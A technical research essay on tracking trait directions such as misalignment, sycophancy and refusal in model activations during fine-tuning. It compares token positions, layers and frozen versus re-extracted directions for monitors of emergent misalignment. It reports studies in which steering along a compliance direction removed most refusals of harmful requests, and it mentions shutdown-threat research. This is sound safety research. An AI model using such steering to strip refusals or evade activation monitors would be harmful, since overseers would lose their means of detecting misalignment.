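With a frozen direction, a constant difference between template tokens and answer tokens cancels when the researcher subtracts the original model's reading. However, using a direction extracted from answer tokens to read a prompt token can reduce sensitivity. Let $d_R$ be the direction from response means, $d_P$ the direction from final prompt tokens at the same layer, and $c$ the cosine between them. If fine-tuning moves the final prompt token by $a$ units along $d_P$, the reading on $d_R$ changes by only $a \times c$. At a cosine of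 0.5, half of the shift is lost, and at zero, movement along $d_P$ does not change the reading at all. $d_R$ may also include components for content or style, and movement along those would register as a trait shift. Checking the cosine takes almost no extra work, because the model already processes the prompt before it writes the answers used for extraction.

There is good evidence that a projection can be meaningful even when it is read at a different token from those used to build the direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* built a misalignment direction for each of three models fine-tuned on bad advice, using activations averaged over each answer in 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. It then measured how much fine-tuning had raised the cosine between that direction and the activation at the final prompt token. At the chosen layer, the mean increase was 0.076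 for the medical model, 0.087 for the financial model and 0.073 for the sports model, and the cosine rose on all ten validation prompts for each model. These increases are small, and there is no random direction to compare them with.

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The researchers ranked heads by how much each one raised this final-prompt-token reading when transplanted from the fine-tuned model into the original. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned models with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned models wrote answers. On nine test prompts, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the same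 layers did not lower the share as much. The answer-derived direction therefore captures something at the final prompt token that influences the answers. However, these directions came from the fine-tuned models, and a direction frozen from the original model might do worse.

**The evil-direction baseline.** Nghiem and colleagues used the final prompt token throughout for their seven traits, but they built their baseline's evil direction from activations averaged over the response tokens, starting with 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers per model. At each checkpoint they measured the change along this direction "over the 20 evaluation prompts". They don't say which tokens they read, whether the checkpoint generated answers to those prompts, or whether the 20 prompts are among the 115 used for the traits.

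If the baseline readings came from the final prompt token, they had a position mismatch that the seven traits did not, and the resulting loss of sensitivity may explain part of the baseline's lower AUROC. If they came from response means, the positions matched, but the readings would include both sampling noise from answers to only 20 prompts and shifts caused by the response text. Projecting activations onto the evil direction at both positions, using the same prompts, would show how much the position matters.

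The readings in the Stanford sycophancy project are clearly response means. The direction also comes from response means according to the write-up's main text, but from the last token alone according to its appendix. If the appendix is right and "last token" refers to the last answer token, the direction comes from a position that often holds a full stop or an end marker, and all of the project's projections are mismatched readings. The steering test supports the direction whichever way the student computed it, but it doesn't measure how sensitive a response mean is to movement along that direction.

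### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare token positions with everything else held fixed. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted trait directions from the same filtered answers, about 200 per condition, in three ways: at the final prompt token, at the first answer token and averaged over the response. They ran every experiment with the final-prompt-token version, because it reflects the model's state before generation, and they report no comparison of the three.

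Their results do show that a direction taken before the answer can control it. Adding a compliance direction at layer 20 cut refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, removing the activations' component along that direction two layers later brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at the same layer left them at 1.6%. However, 56% of Llama's steered answers were neither refusals nor harmful compliance, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic.

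Zhong and Li also kept only the samples whose answers a judge had rated as fitting the condition, so the answers determined which vectors were used, even though the vectors were read before the answer began. This partly fixes a weakness in the approach of Nghiem and colleagues, who contrasted instructions without checking that the model followed them. The filter requires generating answers once, during extraction, and adds no computation to later readings.

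A fair comparison would need to account for how much averaging goes into each direction. A mean over a few hundred answer tokens is less noisy than the vector at a single token, so a direction built from response means could steer more strongly for that reason alone. Building a version from one randomly chosen token per answer would show how much of any advantage comes from averaging. A direction that steers more strongly also doesn't necessarily track fine-tuning better.

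Padding can spoil a comparison that depends on the last token. When prompts of different lengths run in one batch, the software fills out the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these go on the right, the last position of a short prompt is a dummy token. Tsatsos padded on the left so the final positions were real tokens. Zhong and Li found that left-padded batches systematically changed the answers of steered models, so they generated answers one prompt at a time.

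### Traces on the first tokens of unrelated text

Averages that include the start of the input can pick up the subject of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. It uses only the first five tokens, at the middle layer, and averages the activation difference at each position over all samples. It then tests which words a model predicts when these average differences are inserted into its processing.

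For a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text had no special connection to finance. When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, six of them with emergent misalignment. An automated auditor with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as auditors that could only prompt the models.

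The first few tokens have almost no context, so a shift there depends little on the text. If every sample opens with the same start marker, each model computes the same vector for that marker in every sample, so the difference between the two models at that position is a constant that depends only on their weights.

Such a constant can look like a trait shift if it lies partly along the trait direction. Suppose it raises the projection by 4 on only the first five tokens. The average over a 20-token prompt then rises by 1, while the average over a 200-token prompt rises by 0.1. The projection at the final prompt token and the mean over the response tokens don't change, because both leave out the start of the input.

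Leaving out the first tokens is therefore sensible but may not be enough. The researchers attribute the bias to a concept that all the training samples share, and they suspect overfitting. Removing the bias made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. A model that has learned a bias towards finance in all contexts could show the same constant shift at every token, including the final prompt token, and only a control for general drift would reveal it. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, so trajectories from narrow experimental runs may contain more of this topic shift than those from broader training.

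### Matching the position to the question

The final prompt token is useful for studying how the model is inclined to respond before it has written anything, and the response mean for studying the character of its answers. The other positions have narrower uses.

| Position | What the reading can depend on | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | The whole prompt | Disposition before answering; frequent monitoring | Misses traits that develop during the answer |
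| All prompt tokens | The prompt, including its first tokens | How the model represents the prompt itself | Dilution by shared text; topic traces on early tokens |
| Last few prompt tokens | Most or all of the prompt | A less noisy version of the final token | Covers different text under different templates |
| First answer token | The prompt and one word of the answer | How the answer opens, for example with a refusal | Depends heavily on a single word |
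| Response mean | The prompt and the answer | Character of the answer given | Mixes in topic, style, length and instructions |

For either of the two main questions, the direction should ideally come from the same token position as the reading. A study that generates answers at each checkpoint can record both the final prompt token and the response mean in the same run. If only the response mean changes, the shift probably develops while the model writes, and separating its text-driven and weight-driven parts can show whether it reflects more than the wording of the answers. If only the reading at the final prompt token changes, the model may have acquired a disposition that its answers don't yet show, or fine-tuning may have changed how it processes the chat template. Readings on the same prompts in a different chat format would help to tell these apart.

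## Which layer is read

After choosing a token position, a researcher still has one vector per layer to choose from, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same fine-tuning run usually gives a different curve at each layer because trait directions differ between layers, activation vectors get longer with depth, and the effects of weight changes build up as a token's vector moves through the network.

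### Why the curves differ

A trajectory needs activations and a trait direction from the same layer. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so software can project a layer-20 activation onto a layer-10 direction without an error, but the result won't mean much. Every layer's output changes the average difference between activations with and without the trait, so the two directions differ. As with mismatched token positions, the projection would miss part of a real shift and could pick up unrelated ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes each layer's direction from that layer's own activations.

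It's easy to read the wrong layer. Some researchers count layers from 0 and others from 1, and some software lists the token embeddings as entry 0, ahead of the first layer's output. One set of plots in *Stories in Space* (2026) has a note that its layer labels are off by one. "Layer 20" can also mean the residual stream after that layer's attention step or after its feed-forward network.

An error of one layer probably does little harm in most of the network, but it can matter where a persona direction changes abruptly. *Steering at the Source* extracted directions from response means at every layer and compared them by cosine similarity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention step of layer 20 added its output, and then stayed stable to the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp turn came at layer 14. The pattern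 held for all six traits in the study, but a preliminary analysis of gemma-3-12b-it found several sharp turns instead of one.

In Qwen, the curves from layers 22 and 25 measure movement along nearly the same direction, but the curve from layer 15 measures movement along a different one. Nghiem and colleagues read Qwen at layer 16, before the direction turns. But they used final prompt tokens, where the turn may come at a different depth.

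The second reason is length. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of activations with depth as well known in pre-norm transformers, where each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the stream itself. If a layer adds a vector $u$ to an activation $h$, the new squared length is

$$\lVert h + u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot u$$

The activation gets longer unless $u$ points sufficiently against $h$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that layers would have to systematically oppose the existing stream to prevent growth. Suppose the typical activation length is 50 at layer 10 and 150 at layer 25. If fine-tuning moves the activation along the trait direction by 1% of its length at both layers, the projection rises by 0.5 at layer 10 and by 1.5 at layer 25.

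Finally, weight changes accumulate. Let $\Delta u_j$ be the change in what layer $j$ adds when the tuned model reads the same text as the original. If fine-tuning leaves the token embeddings alone, as LoRA usually does, the change in the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta h_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \Delta u_j$$

A reading at layer 16 reflects only the changes that training made to layers 1 to 16. If training altered only layers 20 to 28, a fixed-text trajectory at layer 16 would stay at exactly zero, even if the model had become malicious. A trajectory computed from the model's own answers could still move, because the text would change.

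Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, provide evidence of this build-up. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that expressed high or low levels of the Big Five personality traits, then gave the tuned and original models the same personality questionnaire. The cosine between the two models' activations fell steadily with depth, and the drops were larger and more varied after about layer 16. Cosine ignores length, so longer activations can't explain the fall. On school mathematics problems, the activations did not differ significantly. The comparison covers whole activations, so it doesn't show how much of the change lay along any trait direction.

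Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* reports that when a happiness direction was added at a single layer, its effect disappeared within a few layers, and that steering affected the output only when applied across a range of layers. A trait shift that is large at layer 10 could likewise be gone by layer 20.

### How researchers choose

Many studies copy a layer from earlier work, usually from Chen and colleagues, who tested only every fourth layer. They chose layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. Copying a layer saves a search and prevents researchers from picking the layer that gives the most favorable result. However, the copied layer may not suit a different trait, and there is little reason to expect the same layer number to work in a model with a different depth.

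Another rule is to choose the layer where a direction best separates labelled examples with the property from those without it, ideally on examples not used to extract the direction. *Stories in Space* chose layer 9 this way, because the classifiers for all of its domains were close to their best there. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead fixed a layer about 44% of the way through the model in advance and later checked it against nine other depths.

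Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer with a steering test on each original model, before any fine-tuning. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They extracted directions for all seven traits at several candidate layers.
2. For each layer and trait, they took 20 new prompts and generated answers without steering, with steering towards the trait and with steering away from it. They tried four strengths, each a fraction of the mean activation length at that layer.
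3. They kept the largest strength at which at least 90% of answers stayed coherent at every candidate layer.
4. GPT-5-mini compared the answers in pairs, in random order and without knowing which answer was steered. Steering towards the trait had to beat no steering, and no steering had to beat steering away. An expected win scored 1, a tie 0.5, and a reversal or incoherent answer 0.
5. They averaged the scores with equal weight for each trait.

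| Model | Strength | Layer used | Score (95% interval) | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 14 | 0.689 (0.646 to 0.729) | Layer 16, 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 14 | 0.521 (0.473 to 0.568) | Layer 20, 0.520 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.50 | 16 | 0.561 (0.520 to 0.602) | Layer 14, 0.589 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 21 | 0.634 (0.595 to 0.673) | Layer 24, 0.602 |

In Qwen, steering worked slightly better at layer 14 than at layer 16, but fewer of the answers were coherent (90.4% versus 93.2%). Nghiem and colleagues considered the steering scores close enough to choose layer 16 for its higher coherence.

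The test doesn't separate the leading layers well. In every model, the alternative layer's score lies inside the interval for the chosen layer. A direction with no effect would score about 0.5, so the Mistral result is weak evidence that steering worked at all. It also gives almost no reason to prefer layer 14 to layer 20.

Using the same strength at every layer also means that the most fragile candidate layer limits how hard the others are pushed. Pushes of equal relative size can have different side effects at different layers. Sadeghi and Becker added a truthfulness direction to Llama-3.1-8B at a tenth of the activation's length and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed on neutral sentences. The change was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4. Such differences should be smaller among candidate layers that are close together.

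### How much the choice affects a monitor

Nghiem and colleagues later tested how their choice of layer affected predictions of misalignment. At each of four candidate layers, they extracted the seven directions again and refitted the statistical model, using the same training runs, test runs and danger threshold. AUROC on held-out checkpoints varied across layers by only 0.013 for LLaMA and 0.009 for Gemma. For Mistral and Qwen, AUROC dropped more at the alternative layers.

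The chosen layer gave the highest AUROC in all four models. If the four candidate layers were equally good and the models independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256, so the selection was probably informative. It's odd that the choice of layer mattered more in Mistral, where the steering test was almost uninformative, than in two of the other models.

AUROC can stay stable across layers even when the curves look different. It depends only on how the model ranks the checkpoints, and refitting the model at each layer can account for a shift of 2 at one layer being as worrying as a shift of 6 at another. So the check shows that an alarm refitted at a neighbouring layer would often work about as well. It doesn't justify comparing the heights of raw curves from different layers, or reusing one layer's alarm at another without refitting.

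### A shift that grows with depth

The Stanford sycophancy project shows how hard those heights are to interpret. Besides layer 20, the student read layers 10, 15, 25 and 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the run that rewarded only correct answers, the shift stayed near zero at every layer. In both runs with a sycophancy penalty, it was positive at all five layers and grew steadily with depth.

Accumulating weight changes are an unlikely explanation, because in the one penalised run where the student separated the text-driven and weight-driven parts of the layer-20 shift, essentially all of it was text-driven. The student didn't separate them at layers 25 and 27, so weight changes could still contribute to the shift there.

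Scale could explain much of the growth, perhaps all of it. The same difference in text would produce larger raw numbers at later layers because the activation vectors are longer there. The flat baseline run doesn't rule this out, since scaling up a shift of zero still gives zero. At layer 20, the shifts were only about a tenth of the original model's standard deviation across prompts. The write-up gives no standard deviation for the other layers. If the standard deviation and the raw shift both doubled between layers 20 and 27, the shift would still be about a tenth of a standard deviation at layer 27. Growth in the shift measured in standard deviations would be better evidence that later layers represent the difference more strongly.

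The growth also spans the layers where *Steering at the Source* found a sharp turn in this model's trait direction. If each reading used its own layer's direction, as it should, the points at layers 10 and 15 measure movement along quite different directions from those at layers 25 and 27. Their consistent sign is therefore reassuring, whatever explains their sizes.

### Steering and measuring may favour different layers

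Steering needs a layer whose changes can still influence the rest of the network, while measurement only needs a layer that contains the information. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering and measurement at ten depths in three chat models. The table shows five of the ten layers they tested in Llama-3.1-8B. The reading columns give the AUROC of the best of several directions for separating true from false answers or positive from negative reviews. The steering columns give the effect of adding the difference in means, in units that differ between the two concepts.

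| Layer | Truthfulness, reading | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, reading | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness remained easy to read at layer 28, although steering it there had almost no effect. In all three models, the reading AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth onward. A layer chosen by steering should therefore be adequate for reading unless it is very early. But reading accuracy varies too little across layers to help much in choosing where to steer.

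Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, report a sharper separation between the best layers for reading and steering emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. These layers were, respectively, 27 and 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 25 and 15 in Phi-4-Multimodal, and 10 and 19 in MiniCPM-o. They suggest that steering works best before the model's choice of words is largely fixed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically first appeared among the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, and steering towards joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random vector.

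Some of these gaps are uncertain. The reading peak in Qwen2.5-Omni comes from classifiers trained on audio or images and tested on text, which is harder than reading a trait direction in the kind of text that produced it. In MiniCPM-o, even steering four layers at once had no clear effect, so the location of its steering peak may be mostly noise. The 26-fold difference in steering effect that Wang and colleagues highlight compares steering four layers with steering one. Steering layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as steering layer 27, and its confidence interval narrowly included zero.

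None of this directly shows which layer best tracks fine-tuning. Separating true from false sentences in an unchanged model is a different task from detecting that training has made a model more dangerous. The refitting check by Nghiem and colleagues is closer to tracking a direction across checkpoints, and in Qwen, layer 16 did better on it than the layer that steered best. A steering test is still valuable because it shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the projection doesn't have to be read at the exact layer where the effect peaks.

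### Whether the best layer moves during training

Fine-tuning could change which layer is most informative, for example by altering the later layers more as training continues. The studies above chose a layer once and didn't repeat the selection at successive checkpoints, so there is little evidence on whether this happens. In their pretraining study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used directions from successive checkpoints to steer one finished chat model, always at layer 20. For one trait, directions from checkpoints between 29 billion and 1.25 trillion training tokens had no significant effect, while those from 2.97 trillion tokens onwards did. Because the layer was fixed, it is unclear whether the trait formed late or a usable direction existed earlier at another layer.

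Movement between layers is easier to observe within a single answer. *SYNC* tracked how strongly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B aligned with two personas as the model wrote, after subtracting each layer's usual alignment. In the example it shows, the two personas peaked at very different depths, and one persona's peak moved from later to earlier layers during the answer. The weights were fixed, so this isn't evidence about training, but it means that averaging over the response at one layer can miss part of a trait's expression.

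Switching layers partway through a trajectory would be a poor remedy. The curve could jump at the switch just because activations have larger norms at the new layer. It's better to plot a complete curve for each of several layers. If the curve at layer 14 levels off while the one at layer 24 keeps rising, the later layers are still changing, which the layer 14 curve alone would not show.

### The bias from picking the largest shift

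A researcher who reads several layers may be tempted to report the one with the clearest result. If fine-tuning has no effect on a trait, and independent readings at five layers each have a standard error of 0.08 (roughly that of the penalised Stanford run at layer 20), the largest of the five will average about +0.09. With a 5% false-positive rate at each layer, the chance that at least one looks significant is 23%, and with 28 layers it would be 76%. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so their errors are correlated, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the bias from picking the clearest result.

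Activations tend to be longer at later layers, so the largest raw shift will tend to appear at a late layer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of risky behaviour in models threatened with shutdown, took layer 20 from Chen and colleagues and then checked the choice by comparing five layers between 4 and 20. Layer 20 gave the largest total distance between the centres of four groups of responses, but it was also the deepest of the five, so longer activations alone could have put it first. The results also looked similar at layers 18, 19, 21 and 22, which is more persuasive support for the choice.

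The bias can also exaggerate the contrast with a control. If a researcher picks the layer where the harmful run shifted most and then plots a benign run at the same layer, chance has inflated the first curve but not the second. Choosing the layer with the largest gap between the runs exaggerates the contrast even more.

Selecting on one set of data and reporting on another removes most of the selection bias. When Sadeghi and Becker chose directions and compared layers this way, the AUROC at their preset layer stayed within 0.006 of the best layer's in every case. Selection bias has little effect on readings this strong and stable, but it can distort small effects much more. At two late layers of Gemma, for example, the truthfulness direction that steered best on the first half of their data pushed the model the wrong way on the second half.

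For trajectories, the equivalent is to choose the layer on calibration runs and report results from that layer on new runs, or to choose it using only the original model. Nghiem and colleagues do the latter with a steering test, so the size of a later shift can't influence the choice. Naming a middle layer in advance gives the same protection with less work.

Recording the other layers takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass already produces their activations. With 115 prompts, seven traits and 32 layers, each checkpoint yields 25,760 projections, which need very little storage. A paper can then present the curve from the layer named in advance as its main result and publish the curves from the other layers beside it, including any that show no shift.

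## Taking the direction from the original or the tuned model

A researcher also has to decide which version of the model supplies the trait direction. One can freeze the original model's direction or re-extract it at each checkpoint. Some studies instead use an **endpoint direction** from the end of the run. It can be the tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's on the same text, or the difference between the tuned model's activations on its misaligned and aligned answers.

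With a frozen direction, only changes in the activations can change the curve. Freezing the direction also takes the least computation. Nghiem and colleagues read 2,100 prompts to extract their seven directions but only 115 at each checkpoint, so re-extracting every time would mean reading about 19 times as many prompts per checkpoint. The main worry is that a tuned model may no longer represent the trait along the old direction. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some reassurance. It found that a frozen classifier for harmful requests kept its separation at the request tokens in every tuned model, though some separation was lost at the template's last token where refusal had weakened.

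### How a rotating direction moves the curve

Re-extraction seems to solve this problem by updating the direction along with the model. But it lets the curve move for a second reason. Let $d_0$ be the original model's direction and $d_k$ the one from checkpoint $k$, both of length one. The obvious trajectory value is $\bar h_k \cdot d_k - \bar h_0 \cdot d_0$. Adding and subtracting $\bar h_k \cdot d_0$ gives

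$$\bar h_k \cdot d_k - \bar h_0 \cdot d_0 = \underbrace{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_0}_{\text{activation moved}} + \underbrace{\bar h_k \cdot (d_k - d_0)}_{\text{direction turned}}$$

The first term is the frozen-direction trajectory. The second term multiplies the change in direction by the whole activation, which is usually much longer than the shift that fine-tuning causes.

Suppose the mean activation is (100, 5) and training doesn't change it. The original direction is (0, 1), so the projection is 5. At a later checkpoint, the re-extracted direction has turned 5 degrees towards the first axis, to about (0.087, 0.996). The projection is now 8.7 + 5.0 = 13.7, so the trait appears to have nearly tripled although the activation hasn't changed. If the direction had turned 5 degrees the other way, the projection would have fallen to about −3.7.

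Real activations often have a large component that nearly all prompts share, like the large first coordinate in the example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports activations at one layer of Gemma-3-27B with an average length of about 62,000 and cosines of 0.95 to 0.99 with the centre of the training prompts. At that length, turning a direction by one degree towards the shared component would change the projection by about 1,100.

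A turn towards a random direction would change the projection much less, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation. With an activation of length 100 and 4,096 dimensions, a random turn of 5 degrees would typically change the projection by about 0.14. But the turn might not be random. For example, if activations become longer under the trait-inducing prompt than under the suppressing one, the difference in means includes some of the shared component.

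Projecting both models onto the new direction removes the artefact:

$$\Delta s_k = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_k$$

In the example, both projections are 13.7, so the change is correctly zero. The only extra requirement is to keep the original model's mean activation on the measurement prompts.

The points on this curve still come from different directions, so some of the problem remains. Between two successive checkpoints, the curve changes by

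$$(\bar h_{k+1} - \bar h_k)\cdot d_{k+1} + (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot(d_{k+1} - d_k)$$

The turn now multiplies only the shift accumulated since the start of training. If that shift has length 3, a 5-degree turn can contribute at most 0.26, compared with 8.7 before. If the frozen-direction curve has the same shape when plotted on the same axes, taking the direction from the original or the tuned model makes little difference to the conclusion.

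*RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, makes a similar distinction for refusal. Fine-tuning might move the activations of harmful requests away from a fixed region associated with refusal, or it might change the region itself. A researcher can't tell which has happened from a single number that combines the two.

### When the extraction itself goes wrong

A re-extracted direction can also change even if the model represents the trait exactly as before. Extraction depends on getting the model to behave in two different ways, and fine-tuning can make that harder.

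Suppose training on harmful advice has made a model malicious by default. It gives malicious answers when the system prompt asks for them, but on many questions it also does so when the prompt tells it to be harmless. If the researcher keeps those answers, the "without trait" group contains malicious text and the contrast shrinks. If a judge filters them out, fewer pairs remain. If only 40 of 100 pairs remain, the random error in the direction grows by a factor of about 1.6. The remaining pairs also come disproportionately from questions on which fine-tuning had the least effect, so filtering hides part of the change the researcher wants to study.

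Even without random error, a smaller contrast can look like a rotation. For example, malicious and harmless answers in the original model might differ by 8 units along a malice axis and by 2 along an axis for short answers. If fine-tuning makes the harmless answers more malicious, the differences might become 3 and 2. The vectors (8, 2) and (3, 2) have a cosine of 0.94, although neither axis has moved, because the shortness component now makes up more of the total.

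Scaling the direction to length one hides the cause, so the length of the raw difference is also worth recording. In this example it falls from 8.2 to 3.6, and the researcher would see from this that the contrast has weakened.

Nghiem and colleagues extract the direction from the final prompt token, which avoids the filter but leaves no check on whether the tuned model still follows the instructions. Another option is to run every checkpoint on the same filtered answers from the original model, with the same system prompts, so that only the weights can change the direction.

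Moskvoretskii and colleagues met some of these difficulties when they studied pretraining. At several early checkpoints they couldn't build a direction because the model's answers were incoherent or didn't express the trait, though the model may still have represented it. After supervised fine-tuning, steering the model with its own evil, sycophantic and humorous directions had a larger effect. They think this is probably because directions are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions.

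### Rotation and behaviour

Some researchers report the rotation of a re-extracted direction as a finding. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction, which separates activations on malicious requests from those on benign ones. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes over a mixture of logic problems and general dialogue, and re-extracted the direction during training. Its cosine similarity with the original direction fell throughout training, with the sharpest drop after the first pass and strong changes in the deeper layers.

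Du and colleagues suspected that this drift was one reason fine-tuned models become less safe. To test this, they penalised changes in the training examples' projections onto the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the harmful behaviour. This is evidence that the two are connected, but the penalty restricts how activations can move during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

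In a more recent experiment, the amount of rotation was a poor indicator of how behaviour had changed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on code, German summarisation and science questions in succession, re-extracting the refusal direction after each task. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, training the model either on the supplied refusals and helpful answers or to match the original model's output scores on those examples. The table gives averages over three task orders for Mistral-7B. Refusals are the share of 60 held-out harmful requests that the model refused, and attack success is the share of 240 other harmful requests that it fulfilled.

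| Mistral-7B | Cosine with original direction | Length of raw difference | Refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 2.89 | 72% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 2.08 | 15% | 69.6% |
| Tasks and safety answers | 0.72 | 2.44 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Tasks and matching the original's outputs | 0.98 | 2.92 | 70% | 46.7% |

Training on the tasks alone made the model comply with more harmful requests, while training with safety answers made it refuse almost all of them. Both rotated the direction by almost the same amount, so a plot of cosine against training step would show similar declines for opposite changes in behaviour.

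The extraction also returns a vector whether or not the checkpoint uses it. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction from the activations eliminated 69% of refusals. After training with safety answers, removing the checkpoint's own re-extracted direction eliminated only 6%, even though the model refused nearly every harmful request. Directions taken from later checkpoints therefore each need their own steering or removal test, because a test on the original model doesn't validate them.

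The old direction can still work even after a large rotation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions from the earliest usable checkpoints had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet could still steer the finished chat model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several refusal directions at different stages of its own training method. In each of three final models, seven or eight of these were still significantly more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones, and four to six of them each made the model refuse many benign requests when added individually. A model can evidently keep several usable directions for the same behaviour, and re-extraction may find a different one.

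### How much depends on the wording

To interpret a cosine between checkpoints, we need to know how much the direction varies when the model stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues measured this in their four original models.

They first built directions from random subsets of the extraction prompts, using three of the five system prompts on each side. Twenty subsets for each of seven traits in four models gave 560 directions. Their cosine similarity with the full-set directions averaged 0.94 and exceeded 0.9 for 84% of them. The lowest was 0.68, for power-seeking in Llama.

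They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 system prompts while preserving their meaning and intensity. The new directions had a mean cosine of 0.88 with the old ones, and the lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen. So rewording the instructions can turn a direction by about 28 degrees (the angle for the mean cosine) without any training.

The 0.94 probably understates the variation, because each subset shares its prompts with the full set. Suppose each pair of opposing prompts contributes a common trait vector of length one plus an unrelated quirk with squared length $q$. The expected cosine between three pairs and all five is then roughly

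$$\sqrt{\frac{1+q/5}{1+q/3}}$$

Setting this to 0.94 gives $q \approx 1.2$. Two unrelated sets of five pairs would then have a cosine of $1/(1+q/5)$, or about 0.80. Under this rough model, researchers who write their own prompts for the same trait would probably get noticeably different directions.

The effect on the misalignment monitor was uneven:

| Extraction prompts | Mean cosine with original directions | Missed dangerous checkpoints | False alarms |
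|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Random subsets | 0.94 | 2.8% on average, 7.4% at worst | 5.6% on average |
| Paraphrases | 0.88 | 8.8% | 2.0% |

Paraphrasing the extraction prompts lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.984. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but its predicted misalignment rates had shifted relative to the 6% alarm threshold. Choosing a new threshold reduced the share of missed checkpoints to 4.6%. Rewording the extraction prompts therefore requires recalibration, even when the new directions look similar to the old ones.

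*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives a second estimate of this noise, for refusal directions. Resampling the data gave cosines above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3-8B models after post-training, so a cosine of 0.8 between checkpoints could reflect a real change at one layer and noise at another.

If two estimated directions have cosines $a$ and $b$ with the true directions at their checkpoints, and their errors are unrelated, then

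$$\text{observed cosine} \approx a \times b \times \text{true cosine}$$

With $a = b = 0.95$, a direction that hasn't changed will give an observed cosine of about 0.90, so a cosine of 0.9 between checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean the direction has drifted.

What a cosine between the original and tuned models' directions shows depends on the extraction method. When each checkpoint writes new answers, sampling and filtering introduce new errors. When every checkpoint reads the same prompts and writes nothing, identical weights give identical directions (apart from rounding), so a cosine of 0.9 does show that training changed the direction. It doesn't show whether training changed the part related to the trait or the part related to the wording of those prompts. Repeating the comparison with a second set of prompts helps to separate these. If training moves each set's direction towards the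 other set's tuned direction, the change is less likely to be a quirk of the wording.

A frozen direction also depends on wording, but the researcher chooses the wording once, and that choice affects every checkpoint in the same way. For most trajectories, a frozen direction seems better for the main curve, with re-extraction at a few checkpoints as a check. If the re-extracted directions differ by more than the noise in the original model, that is a reason to investigate before trusting either curve.

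### Tracking a run along its own endpoint

Endpoint directions require no description of the trait and no contrasting system prompts, so they can pick up changes that nobody thought to look for. However, using one to plot the run that produced it is circular. If $K$ is the last checkpoint, the tuned-minus-original direction is

$$e = \frac{\bar h_K - \bar h_0}{\lVert \bar h_K - \bar h_0 \rVert}$$

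The final point on the run's own curve is $(\bar h_K - \bar h_0)\cdot e$, which equals the full distance the activation moved. No other unit vector could give a higher value. A run on school mathematics would also end at the largest possible value along its own endpoint direction, so the height of the curve is not evidence for or against misalignment.

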